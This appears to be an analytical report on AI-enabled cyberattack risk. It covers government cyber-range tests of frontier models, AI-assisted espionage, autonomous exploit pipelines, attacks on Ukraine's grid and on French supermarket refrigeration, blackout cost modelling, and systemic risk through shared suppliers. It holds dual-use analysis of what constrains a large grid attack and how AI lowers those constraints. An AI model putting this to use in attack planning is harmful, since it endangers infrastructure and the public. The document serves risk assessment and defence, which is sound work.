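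Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend by so much that the test could hardly measure them. Only six tasks in the test would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years, but Anthropic announced Mythos about six months after it released Sonnet 4.5.

These numbers are imprecise. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest, and it has few timings for the longest ones. It also limits how much text a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable but restricts what the best models can do. AISI does not know whether the two models' results reflect a faster trend or a single jump. The Astra models' results make a single jump less likely, although they come from a different test.

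### What the tests leave out

AISI's early ranges had no defenders, and setting off an alarm did not count against a model. Zero Energy added automatic protection on individual machines but still had no security team to notice and remove an intruder. AISI also removed the models' safeguards for the test, and it had to switch off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the test shows little about whether they could have got in from outside.

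The lack of defenders in test ranges matters most, because models have improved least at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52 percent of tasks that involve evading detection, against 51 percent for its predecessor, even as its other scores rose. Google finds that AI tools used in real attacks also "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. An organisation that watches its network around the clock might therefore stop an attack that would succeed in a test range. But a fast attack can be over before anyone reacts, and many organisations have nobody watching at night.

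In other ways the tests are harder than reality. Zero Energy had no neglected old machines and no employees to deceive, and the network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI also had the models work alone, and they might have done better with an expert guiding them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

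The tests show that models can do the technical work of a serious intrusion cheaply and repeatedly. How often they would succeed against an alert defender is still unknown, and RAND's researchers note that tests with live defenders are much more complex and expensive to build.

### AI in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign against about 30 targets. The group used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of research and incidents, also reports this figure. It comes from Anthropic's own investigation and measures the amount of work rather than its importance.

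In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published on 19 August, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run machinery such as pumps and production lines. They said the targets were in the United States, mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such attack tools.

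The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring these systems and refining their tools so that they could cause disruption later. The warning is serious because these controllers can damage equipment and injure people, but the agencies did not report that anyone had disrupted a plant.

In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. On 16 November it declared that the era of autonomous attacks had begun. Its analysts had found a server on which a group of AI agents studied new patches for popular web programs, worked out which flaws the patches fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on those flaws without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims.

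The declaration sounds more sweeping than the finding. A person still set the system up, and its targets seem to have been French media, entertainment and education websites rather than power stations or banks. Google distinguishes what it saw from a fully autonomous attack, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. It also announced the findings alongside AI security products that it sells. Still, attackers had automated the step from patch to attack, which determines how long defenders have to update their machines.

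Some attacks have begun to affect public services. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services of the UK's benefits department, the Department for Work and Pensions, for days. None of these cases comes near the thresholds for a catastrophe, and most of them relied on known flaws and stolen passwords.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. AISI tried several on its own systems and reports that each found something worth patching. Two UK government pilots used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Google says it may have prevented one planned large-scale attack by discovering the exploit first.

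Google found that the number of disclosed flaws and the number of exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security. Defenders therefore have more dangerous flaws to fix and must pick them out from many more harmless ones.

Defenders also face false alarms. After two patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security teams had to check each one.

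After a flaw is found, somebody still has to confirm it, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and release the patch. Irregular, for example, withheld the technical details of the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found, because some may still be present in products people use. Many free programs depend on volunteers, and AI can send these volunteers reports much faster than they can handle them.

### Do attackers gain first and defenders later?

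Many specialists expect AI to help attackers at first and defenders in the long run. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicts a "near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged", according to Axios. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can use it as soon as it is ready, while the defender needs a patch for every serious flaw and has to install it on every machine.

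Defenders have reason for hope if software contains a limited number of flaws that anyone can find at a reasonable cost, because a developer can then run the best models on a program before releasing it and remove those flaws for all users at once. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's version of this idea, that a system becomes secure when its defenders spend more on finding exploits than attackers will. A large software company can outspend attackers, but a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of firms use probably can't unless someone else pays.

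Defenders may also get the best models first if developers restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. That advantage lasts until someone releases a comparable *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

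Even a long head start helps defenders only if patches reach the machines that need them. If patches come out at random times and attackers need four days to turn one into an attack, a company that updates its machines once a month is open to attack for about 11 days per flaw on average. If attackers needed 30 days, as they easily might have a few years ago, the company would not be exposed at all. A plant that updates once a year is exposed for an average of about 180 days per flaw if attackers need four days, and about 150 if they need 30.

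Faster attacks therefore do the most harm to organisations that used to patch just in time. The plant was already exposed for months, but few people had the skill to attack its equipment or thought it worth the trouble. It loses that protection when the skill is easy to obtain and attackers can handle many targets, and a better supply of patches does not restore it.

Operators of essential services often have good reasons to update slowly. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, lists continuous operation, short testing windows and old equipment among the constraints. A water company can't stop pumping whenever a patch comes out, and a faulty update could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. The NCSC tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. The US agencies tell owners of Siemens controllers to patch as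 soon as possible, but also to test every update first and check that it suits their equipment. Even a well-staffed utility would struggle to do that testing and still deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

Small utilities have even less chance. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, describes a water utility with 900 employees that has "one IT person covering everything from email to the PLCs". Watters has services to sell, but General Timothy Haugh, a former head of the US National Security Agency, also expects the shift to hit under-resourced sectors hardest. Haugh thinks the federal government will have to step in.

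The argument that defenders will catch up is convincing for products such as browsers and phones, whose makers have money and can update most devices automatically, but weak for a small water company with ten-year-old controllers. Even if AI finds every important flaw in those controllers and the manufacturer fixes them all, the company will stay exposed until someone takes the time to install the patches or disconnects the controllers from the internet.

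## What would it take to black out a large region?

A blackout across a large region would disrupt water, payments, transport and hospitals, because they all need electricity. That would be far worse than an attack on one small water company, which would do mostly local damage. Researchers have studied regional blackouts more closely than any other deliberate cyber catastrophe, and they can compare them with two real attacks, both much smaller.

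### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

On December 23, 2015, intruders took control of systems at three regional power distributors in Ukraine, all within half an hour, and cut off about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with the companies' staff, reports that several people did this remotely, using the companies' own software. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian state. Each customer is a connection, such as a household or shop, so more than 225,000 people probably lost power.

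The intruders also tried to slow the repair by wiping computers and disabling equipment at substations. They also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute.

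Engineers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and all service returned within three to six hours. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that even the Ukrainian companies went without automatic control for almost a year.

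The second attack hit a single transmission substation outside Kyiv on December 17, 2016. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report*, from a US government programme, says that parts of the city and the surrounding region lost power for over an hour. The attack disconnected about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, according to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026).

The 2016 outage was shorter than the one in 2015, but the method was more worrying. Lee and Conway write that a malicious program could do in 45 seconds what had taken about 20 people 45 minutes by hand in 2015. The security company Dragos, which Lee runs, later concluded that the attackers had also wanted to damage equipment when engineers restored the power. That attempt failed, but if it had worked, the outage might have lasted "months or longer", according to SecurityWeek.

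### What $100 billion of damage requires

In van der Merwe's report for GovAI, $100 billion of damage takes about 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That implies a cost per person per day of

$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) ≈ $143

GovAI describes this blackout as causing four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. The Ukrainian attack of 2015 provides a rough check:

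- GovAI's blackout: 100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours
- Ukraine, 2015: 225,000 customers × 6 hours = 1.35 million customer-hours

The first number is about 12,400 times the second. If each connection served 2.5 people, the ratio would fall to about 5,000. If the average customer waited three hours instead of six, the ratio would double. Any reasonable choice of assumptions gives a ratio somewhere near 10,000, which is consistent with GovAI's description.

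The report considers two ways to cause such a blackout. In one, attackers physically damage critical grid equipment, and the power stays off because repairs take a long time. In the other, they set off a cascading blackout, in which the loss of some parts of the grid makes other parts fail or shut down to prevent damage. Most equipment survives a cascade, so operators can normally restart the grid within a day or two. To cause such a blackout this way, attackers would have to keep disrupting the recovery for a week. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former US defense secretary Leon Panetta worries that AI will help adversaries cut the power faster and perhaps disable the backup systems too.

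GovAI found that no single technical step on either path is hard enough to block the whole attack. The limit on attackers is their capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

### Why the cost estimates differ

The blackout scenario that Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published in 2015 affects 93 million people, about as many as GovAI's, but its headline cost ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In the two milder of its three versions, malware damages 50 large generators in the north-eastern United States, about 7 percent of those in the two grid regions it attacks. In the extreme version, it damages 100.

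Some people get their power back much sooner than others, so the table uses the average time without it. The last two columns divide each cost by 93 million people and by that average.

| Version | Average days without power | Direct losses | Lost GDP over five years | Direct losses per person per day | Lost GDP per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | $60.9 billion | $243 billion | $173 | $691 |
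| Longer | 8.08 | $130.2 billion | $544 billion | $173 | $724 |
| Extreme | 13.83 | $222.8 billion | $1,024 billion | $173 | $796 |

The direct losses are close to GovAI's rate of $143, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the wider measure, lost GDP. This includes the effects of factories elsewhere running out of parts, exports getting stuck in closed ports, and business confidence falling. In the model, the economy takes more than two years to recover. Direct losses grow in proportion to the length of the outage, but the wider losses grow faster because after a long blackout some businesses move away and some foreign investors go elsewhere.

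How hard a $100 billion attack looks depends heavily on how the cost of a blackout is measured. At $691 per person per day, a blackout affecting 100 million people would reach $100 billion in about a day and a half. Causing one that long would be much easier than keeping the power off for a week.

The blackout of August 2003, which began by accident and affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, suggests that the wider rate is too high for short outages. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) cites a US Department of Energy estimate of $4 billion to $10 billion in American losses. One day without power for 50 million people would cost about $7 billion at GovAI's rate and $35 billion at the wider one. The comparison is rough because some people waited longer than a day for power and the department's estimate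 leaves out Canada, but it favours GovAI's rate for blackouts of a day or two. There is no comparable check for a blackout of several weeks, where the wider losses matter most.

Even direct losses depend on a debatable number, the *value of lost load*, which is what a unit of electricity is worth to the customer who doesn't get it. In the Lloyd's scenario, direct losses are about 53 times what the power companies would have charged for the missing electricity. Several studies estimate the value for industrial customers at between $10 and $50 per kilowatt-hour. Shops, offices and other commercial customers would pay about twice as much as industrial ones to avoid an outage, while households lose the least per unit. A blackout in a business district would therefore cost more than one in a suburb that uses the same amount of power.

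Assumptions about repair matter at least as much. *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (2021) describes a scenario in which a solar storm blacks out most of the north-eastern United States. Half the population has power again after 16 hours, three quarters after a day, and everyone after two days. The average person waits about 26 hours, compared with 91 hours in the mildest Lloyd's version, so the same number of people would spend about three and a half times as many hours without power in the Lloyd's scenario.

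Lloyd's and Cambridge attribute the slower recovery to uncertainty about the cause. Engineers know what happened after a storm, but in the attack scenario utilities don't know why their generators broke, so they keep undamaged ones switched off for fear of losing those too. Some areas therefore wait up to two weeks for power. Better information about the attack could shorten the blackout considerably, even if repairs took just as long.

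### Why coordination is the hard part

E-ISAC and SANS judged that the attackers who hit three power companies in 2015 were strongest in their ability to study their targets over a long period and then carry out a synchronised attack at many sites. They spent six months learning how the operators worked, according to Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, and they succeeded without an unusual hacking tool or unknown software flaws.

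In the Lloyd's and Cambridge scenario, the attackers have to get into at least 70 control rooms. American power companies use different generators, control software and security arrangements, so a method that works at one plant may fail at the next. The attackers also have to damage the generators at nearly the same time. If generators broke one after another over several days, operators would recognise the problem after two or three and take the rest safely offline.

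Secrecy becomes harder with every additional target. Suppose each of 70 control rooms has a 1 percent chance of discovering the intruders during the months of preparation, and a single discovery is enough to warn everyone. If the chances are independent, the attackers go unnoticed 49 percent of the time (0.99^70). If each control room has a 5 percent chance, they go unnoticed only 3 percent of the time. This calculation overstates the defenders' chances, because a discovery warns the other companies only if the company that made it tells them. In the Lloyd's scenario, a few companies notice strange traffic, take it for a fault, clean the machines and tell nobody.

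AI could greatly reduce the labour involved. Lloyd's and Cambridge estimated in 2015 that an attack like this would cost several million dollars. GPT-6.2 Astra now typically needs $168 of computing to take over the hardened test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A hundred such runs would cost about $17,000 and could take place at once. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that cyber operations used to be hard to synchronise, but that AI now automates much of the work of running them quickly, at scale and together.

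The variety of equipment may also protect the grid less than it used to. Lee and Conway write that attackers had to customise their attacks for each industrial site for decades, but companies have since standardised their equipment for good operational reasons. In 2022, Dragos and US agencies announced the discovery of PIPEDREAM, a set of attack tools that can work in almost any industrial environment. They found it before anyone had used it. If AI agents can adapt an attack to each site with little effort, the remaining differences between sites will also provide less protection.

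But a test network with no security team and no turbines is very different from a power grid, and models have improved least at staying hidden. Attackers also cannot rehearse on a whole grid, so they don't know how it will respond until they attack. In 2016, attackers who had blacked out part of Ukraine a year earlier targeted a single substation and still failed to break its equipment. AI will probably make the labour cheap well before it solves the problems of secrecy and physical damage. GovAI's constraint is therefore likely to weaken, though perhaps not quickly enough to make the $100 billion attack easy.

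### Who is able, and who is willing?

GovAI thinks top-tier states may already be able to black out a large region, but finds that the prospect of retaliation or escalation significantly limits their willingness to do so outside active conflict. A government that blacked out a third of the United States for a week would have to expect a military response.

This restraint is weaker for smaller attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a model of sabotage by a leading state-level team that wants to be able to knock out part of the US grid during a future crisis. The attackers aim to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. In this scenario, about one million customers lose power. With 2.5 people per customer and GovAI's rate, the outage would cost about $360 million a day, so it would have to last almost six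 days to reach $2 billion. A state that reasons this way would deliberately keep the damage far below $100 billion.

Retaliation also deters a government more from using its access than from acquiring it. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid, although a senior US energy official said the threat was escalating. One would expect the same record whether foreign states lack the ability to cause a blackout or are saving it for a war.

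Attackers fear retaliation only if they expect the victim to identify them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could encourage a government that thinks it can stay anonymous. In the Lloyd's scenario, investigators never positively identify the culprits. I doubt that staying anonymous would be as easy for the largest attacks, because few governments could carry one out and the victim would have strong reason to keep looking. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia shortly after the 2015 attack. An attacker who wants concessions also has to let the victim know who is responsible.

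*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorists and other small groups may be more willing than states to attack essential services, because they are less accountable and less worried about retaliation. So far they have lacked the ability. In 2015, Lloyd's and Cambridge also doubted that most such groups would want to mount such an attack. Criminals have easier ways to make money, and terrorists have usually preferred attacks that kill many people directly. Political activists might be willing but had never shown the organisation or resources required. An attack then needed a skilled team and a lot of money, and the 2015 judgements about ability are now less reliable than those about motive.

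The countries between these extremes are harder to classify. According to Lloyd's and Cambridge, more than 20 countries had or were developing national cyber teams by 2015, and analysts considered at least six of them advanced. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* warns that an AI able to carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure on its own may be easier to acquire than nuclear weapons and could disrupt the balance of power.

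### Is $10 billion a better trigger than $100 billion?

GovAI thinks $10 billion in damage may be a more useful trigger for costly safeguards than $100 billion, for two reasons. A model that let unskilled attackers do $100 billion of damage would probably be more dangerous in other fields. And if AI made such an attack easier for top-tier states, the effect on the overall risk would be unclear, because lack of ability may not be what is stopping them.

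At $143 per person per day, $10 billion of damage means 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day. That is more than a thousand times the size of the Ukrainian attack of 2015. But the accidental blackout of 2003 caused about $10 billion of damage on the highest official estimate, so an event of this size is physically plausible.

One objection to GovAI's argument is that discovering a danger in another field does not protect against cyberattacks. A developer that finds its model can help someone make a biological weapon may add filters for biology questions, which would do nothing to stop an intrusion into a power company. GovAI can answer that a $10 billion cyber threshold would come into force first and cover larger attacks as well. This answer holds if the safeguards at that threshold are strong enough for the larger attacks too. If developers plan to reserve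 their strictest measures for the worst cases, they still need a second, higher threshold.

The argument is weakest for the middle group of countries. They lack the capacity of the leading cyber powers, so AI could significantly increase what they can do, and some may already be in a conflict where the threat of retaliation deters them much less. A model could enable such a country to cause a very large blackout without being good enough to make an unskilled person equally dangerous. This seems to me the best reason to keep using the $100 billion scenario, which GovAI still considers useful for understanding the wider risk to infrastructure.

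A lower trigger is difficult to apply because attackers can already do that much damage without AI. NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage without it, so showing that someone could use a model in an attack of that size proves little, and a developer has to estimate how much the model adds to what attackers could do anyway. There is still a reason to act at the lower figure. Attackers cannot control the damage precisely, as NotPetya showed, and cyber losses are heavy-tailed, so anyone who can cause a $10 billion blackout has some chance of causing a much larger one by mistake.

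Developers can't measure either figure directly with a test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies handle this differently. Google DeepMind defines its first cyber level by the harm a model adds, while OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can do. If GovAI is right about coordination, the most informative test for the grid would measure how many networks a model can enter and keep access to at once without being detected. The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges each imitate a single organisation, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show how many networks a model could hold.

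## How could one failure reach thousands of organisations at once?

An attacker can reach thousands of organisations at once through a *shared dependency*, which is a supplier, program or device that they all rely on. The makers of NotPetya reached companies across Ukraine by tampering with one accounting program. A supplier's mistake can spread in the same way.

### The same average and a much worse day

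Suppose 100 firms each run their own systems, and each firm's systems fail on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. On average, one firm is down each day. The chance that all 100 fail on the same day is 0.01^100, or 1 in 10^200. Ten or more would fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years.

Now suppose all 100 firms move to one supplier that also fails on 1 percent of days. On 99 days out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day every firm is down. The average is still one firm down per day.

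| Arrangement | Average number of firms down | Ten or more down | All 100 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems that fail on 1% of days | 1 | once in 36,000 years | never, in practice |
| One supplier that fails on 1% of days | 1 | every 100 days | every 100 days |
| Mostly separate systems, with a tenth of each firm's failures coming from a shared supplier | 1 | every 1,000 days | every 1,000 days |
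| One better supplier that fails on 0.1% of days | 0.1 | every 1,000 days | every 1,000 days |

The third row is probably the most realistic. Even if a shared supplier causes only a tenth of each firm's failures, a total outage goes from being impossible to happening every few years. No firm could learn this from its own records, because in each of the first three rows it has one failure about every 100 days.

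The last row shows why firms accept the arrangement anyway. A large cloud company, which rents out computing power and storage, usually runs its machines better than a small firm could, so each customer has fewer outages than before. But the customers now have their outages on the same day, and much of the harm falls on other people. Shoppers can pay with another bank's card if one bank's cards stop working, but not if every bank's cards do. A hundred failures on one day can therefore do far more harm than the same number spread over a few months. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, makes the general argument that private firms may have too little incentive to invest in cybersecurity from society's point of view.

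The example exaggerates in one respect, since real suppliers rarely fail completely. An outage may hit only one region or service, and some customers have a fallback.

### Two mistakes

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and looks for intruders. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. The update could crash so many machines because security updates are supposed to reach every customer quickly. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, cites estimates of more than $5 billion in costs for Fortune 500 companies alone. That is about half the usual estimate for NotPetya.

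On October 20, 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, stopped working. Amazon traced the outage to a defect in software that automatically manages internet addresses, so this was a mistake too. Retail Banker International reports that the outage affected Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in Britain, and that customers of the Australian bank ANZ had trouble on and off for much of the day. It also reports that AWS holds up to 30 percent of the cloud market, Microsoft about 20 percent and Google 13 percent.

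Exactly a year later, a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted several financial companies. Customers of the digital bank Revolut had problems with its app, card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals, according to a speech by the chair of the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks (FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*).

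AI could make such mistakes more common even if nobody uses it to attack. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, about 20 times its normal rate, as AI models found more flaws. Suppliers and their customers now have to install more fixes with less time to test each one, and every rushed change could break something. The Bank therefore expects more errors and disruption even if defenders stay ahead of attackers.

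### The attack on supermarket refrigerators

On the night of October 11–12, 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration equipment in hundreds of French supermarkets and made it defrost, heating some units to 50°C. The heating lasted about six hours, and staff arrived to find thawed food and water running out of the freezers, according to Volný's *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety* (2026), a Czech news report. Paris prosecutors linked the attack to fires (Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack*, 2026), but Les Mousquetaires, which owns the Intermarché chain, had received no reports of fires in its own stores (Eastern Eye, *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*).

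No investigator has confirmed that the attackers used AI. The case matters here because a deliberate attack did physical damage at many companies at once, and researchers had measured the shared weakness a few days earlier.

Many of the stores used controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* (2026) describes an internet scan by the security firm IPinfo on October 6 and 7. The scan found 1,331 control panels for Danfoss refrigeration systems in France that anyone could reach, compared with 1,197 across 72 other countries and territories. About 85 percent of the French ones ran software with known flaws, including 527 old controllers that Danfoss no longer supports. The share abroad was 84 percent, so French operators were no more careless about updates than others, but they had put far more of these controllers online.

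The supermarkets may not have known how much they depended on Danfoss. The head of Coopérative U, one of the chains, said its stores got the equipment through their refrigeration contractors rather than from the manufacturer. A retailer's list of suppliers would have included the contractors, but not necessarily Danfoss.

Estimates of the damage grew as stores checked their equipment. Intermarché first confirmed 150 affected stores, and Playtech's *Atacurile cibernetice asupra supermarketurilor din Europa au provocat pierderi* (2026), a Romanian summary of reporting by the security news site Dark Reading, later put the French total at about 700. Two stores in the Alsatian town of Haguenau together lost €270,000 worth of goods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. If all 700 stores had the same average loss, the total would be about €95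 million. The head of Intermarché estimated national losses in the tens of millions, which fits if the Haguenau stores lost more than most.

That is a small fraction of SB 53's billion-dollar threshold. The attack reached many places but took out only a small part of each chain, such as 80 of Carrefour's 6,000 stores, so people could shop elsewhere. An attack on the warehouses that supply the stores could do much more damage, because each warehouse serves many shops. Volný notes that cold stores and food warehouses use similar controllers.

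A second wave hit shops in several other European countries in early November. The Belgian chain Delhaize had problems in dozens of stores, but its distribution centres kept working, according to Libnanews' *Cyberattacks* (2026). On November 4, two pro-Russian hacker groups claimed responsibility. Both had shown interest in this kind of equipment before October, but nobody has proved their claim, according to Lazzaroni's *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (2026).

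These attacks were hardly black swans, because in August researchers at the security company Claroty had publicly demonstrated how an intruder could disable the cooling on a Danfoss controller while it displayed false temperatures. Anyone who ran one of these controllers had a specific warning two months before the attacks, though it isn't clear that the attackers used the same flaws.

| Event | Attack or mistake? | What the victims shared | Reach | Cost |
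|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Mistake | Security software | 8.5 million computers | More than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies |
| AWS, October 2025 | Mistake | Cloud provider | Banks and many apps in several countries | No agreed total |
| Refrigerators, October 2026 | Attack | Controllers open to the internet | About 700 stores in France | Perhaps tens of millions of euros |

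The mistake at CrowdStrike cost far more than the attack on the refrigerators. A supplier's update goes to every customer automatically, while the attackers could reach only the controllers left open to the internet. The worst combination would be an attacker who controls a supplier's updates, as in NotPetya.

### From a compromised supplier to a run on the banks

Financial companies rely on the same cloud services, operating systems, free software and payment networks. Adrian and colleagues think the main danger AI poses to them is the scale of attacks rather than new kinds of attack. Attackers could find a flaw in a common program and exploit it at many institutions before anyone has time to fix it. Several authorities have described how this could turn into a financial crisis, and their accounts fit together roughly as follows.

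One failure could reach many organisations through a supplier they share. In the second of three scenarios in the Bank of England's report, large banks have improved their defences, but smaller suppliers and makers of common software components have not kept up. Attackers get into one of these suppliers, or the supplier shuts down its service as a precaution. Either way, several banks lose the service at once, including banks whose own networks are secure.

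When payments stop, the systems that matter most are those that move money between banks and those for *clearing and settlement*, which work out what each side of a trade owes and complete the exchange. The ESRB considers these especially vulnerable because they are hard to replace. Although a bank can eventually find another software supplier, it can't switch to another central payment system during an outage. Such outages have already happened by accident. Adrian and colleagues cite a technical problem in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and an outage of TARGET, the euro area's equivalent, in February 2025, and say that such disruptions have spilled over into core financial markets.

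If the attackers have also altered or destroyed records, the bank may be in the situation the chair of the Single Resolution Board describes, losing deposits quickly and unable to establish with confidence how much cash it has left. The authorities then have to decide whether it is failing. Its condition may get worse while they wait for reliable figures, but if they act without them, they may close a bank that could have survived.

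Finally, customers can spread the harm by moving their money. In one of the ESRB's scenarios, repeated attacks on smaller banks lead customers to transfer their deposits to larger ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which raises their borrowing costs and drives away more money. Even banks that weren't attacked can lose deposits, because customers can't tell which bank will be next. The larger banks end up with even more of the system's customers, so a later failure at one of them would affect more people.

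In the ESRB's most severe scenario, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems and spreads false information to increase the panic. It also leaks the AI model it used, so that criminals and activists can join in.

The first half of this chain is much better supported than the second. Suppliers have failed, and payments have stopped, several times in the past few years. But the outages of 2023 and 2025 didn't lead to bank runs, probably because service returned quickly and nobody doubted that their money was still there. Customers also can't withdraw money during an outage. A run seems more likely if some banks keep working while others are down, or in the first hours after service returns, and far more likely if customers hear that their balances may be wrong. Corrupted records are therefore more dangerous than a long outage, and none of the outages above showed how people would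 react to corrupted records.

The authorities have become more worried during 2026. The ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). In August, Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to coordinate financial regulation. He urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. That headline overstates the warning. In the FSB's summary (2026), cyber risk comes first among the dangers of frontier AI, but Bailey also warned about government debt, private credit and heavy borrowing in equity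 markets.

These warnings are not independent, because Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England and the Bank's report cites the IMF's work. None of the institutions gives a probability for a system-wide crisis, and the ESRB says that its scenarios imply nothing about likelihood. The warnings are good evidence of how a crisis could spread, but they don't help much in estimating how often to expect one.

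In July, Bailey (2026) also told a parliamentary committee that success in simulated tests did not show that AI could reliably attack well-defended targets, and that the most advanced models were expensive to use at scale. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over the AI Security Institute's hardened test network at low cost, which weakens the second point. That network had no security team, so the first point still holds.

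### AI providers as a shared dependency

Banks can use AI to find and fix flaws faster, but this creates a new shared dependency. In the Bank of England's best scenario, defenders stay ahead of attackers partly because they use frontier models, and many firms come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix vulnerabilities. An outage at one of those companies would weaken many firms' defences at once. An attacker who knew about the outage, or had caused it, could strike before it ended.

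Switching to another AI company may not help, because the two companies may share a supplier. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, users reported problems with ChatGPT, Claude and Google's own Vertex AI, according to EMARKETER's *Google Cloud outage is latest case of pushing infrastructure*. The reports come from Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints. They also list AWS and Microsoft's cloud, so some users may have blamed the wrong service. Still, a bank that had contracts with two AI companies could have lost access to both that day.

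A model can also fail without going offline. If a hundred banks check their software with the same model, any flaw it systematically misses will stay in all hundred systems, and each bank will believe it has checked its software. John Schindler, the FSB's secretary general, has said of AI in finance generally that a weakness in one widely used model could affect many institutions and countries.

Governments can also cut off access. The ESRB reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable cyber models for all customers. Almost all leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so European banks that build their defences around these models depend on foreign governments as well as on the companies, and could lose access even if the companies' systems never failed.

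### What does a second supplier cure?

The obvious remedy is to use several suppliers, but how much this helps depends on how firms use them. Suppose each of two suppliers fails on 1 percent of days.

| How the 100 firms use them | All firms down | At least half down | Average number down |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use one supplier | every 100 days | every 100 days | 1 |
| Half use each supplier | every 27 years | every 50 days | 1 |
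| Every firm can switch between the two | every 27 years | every 27 years | 0.01 |
| Every firm can switch, but the suppliers share a component that causes a tenth of each one's failures | every 2.5 years | every 2.5 years | 0.1 |

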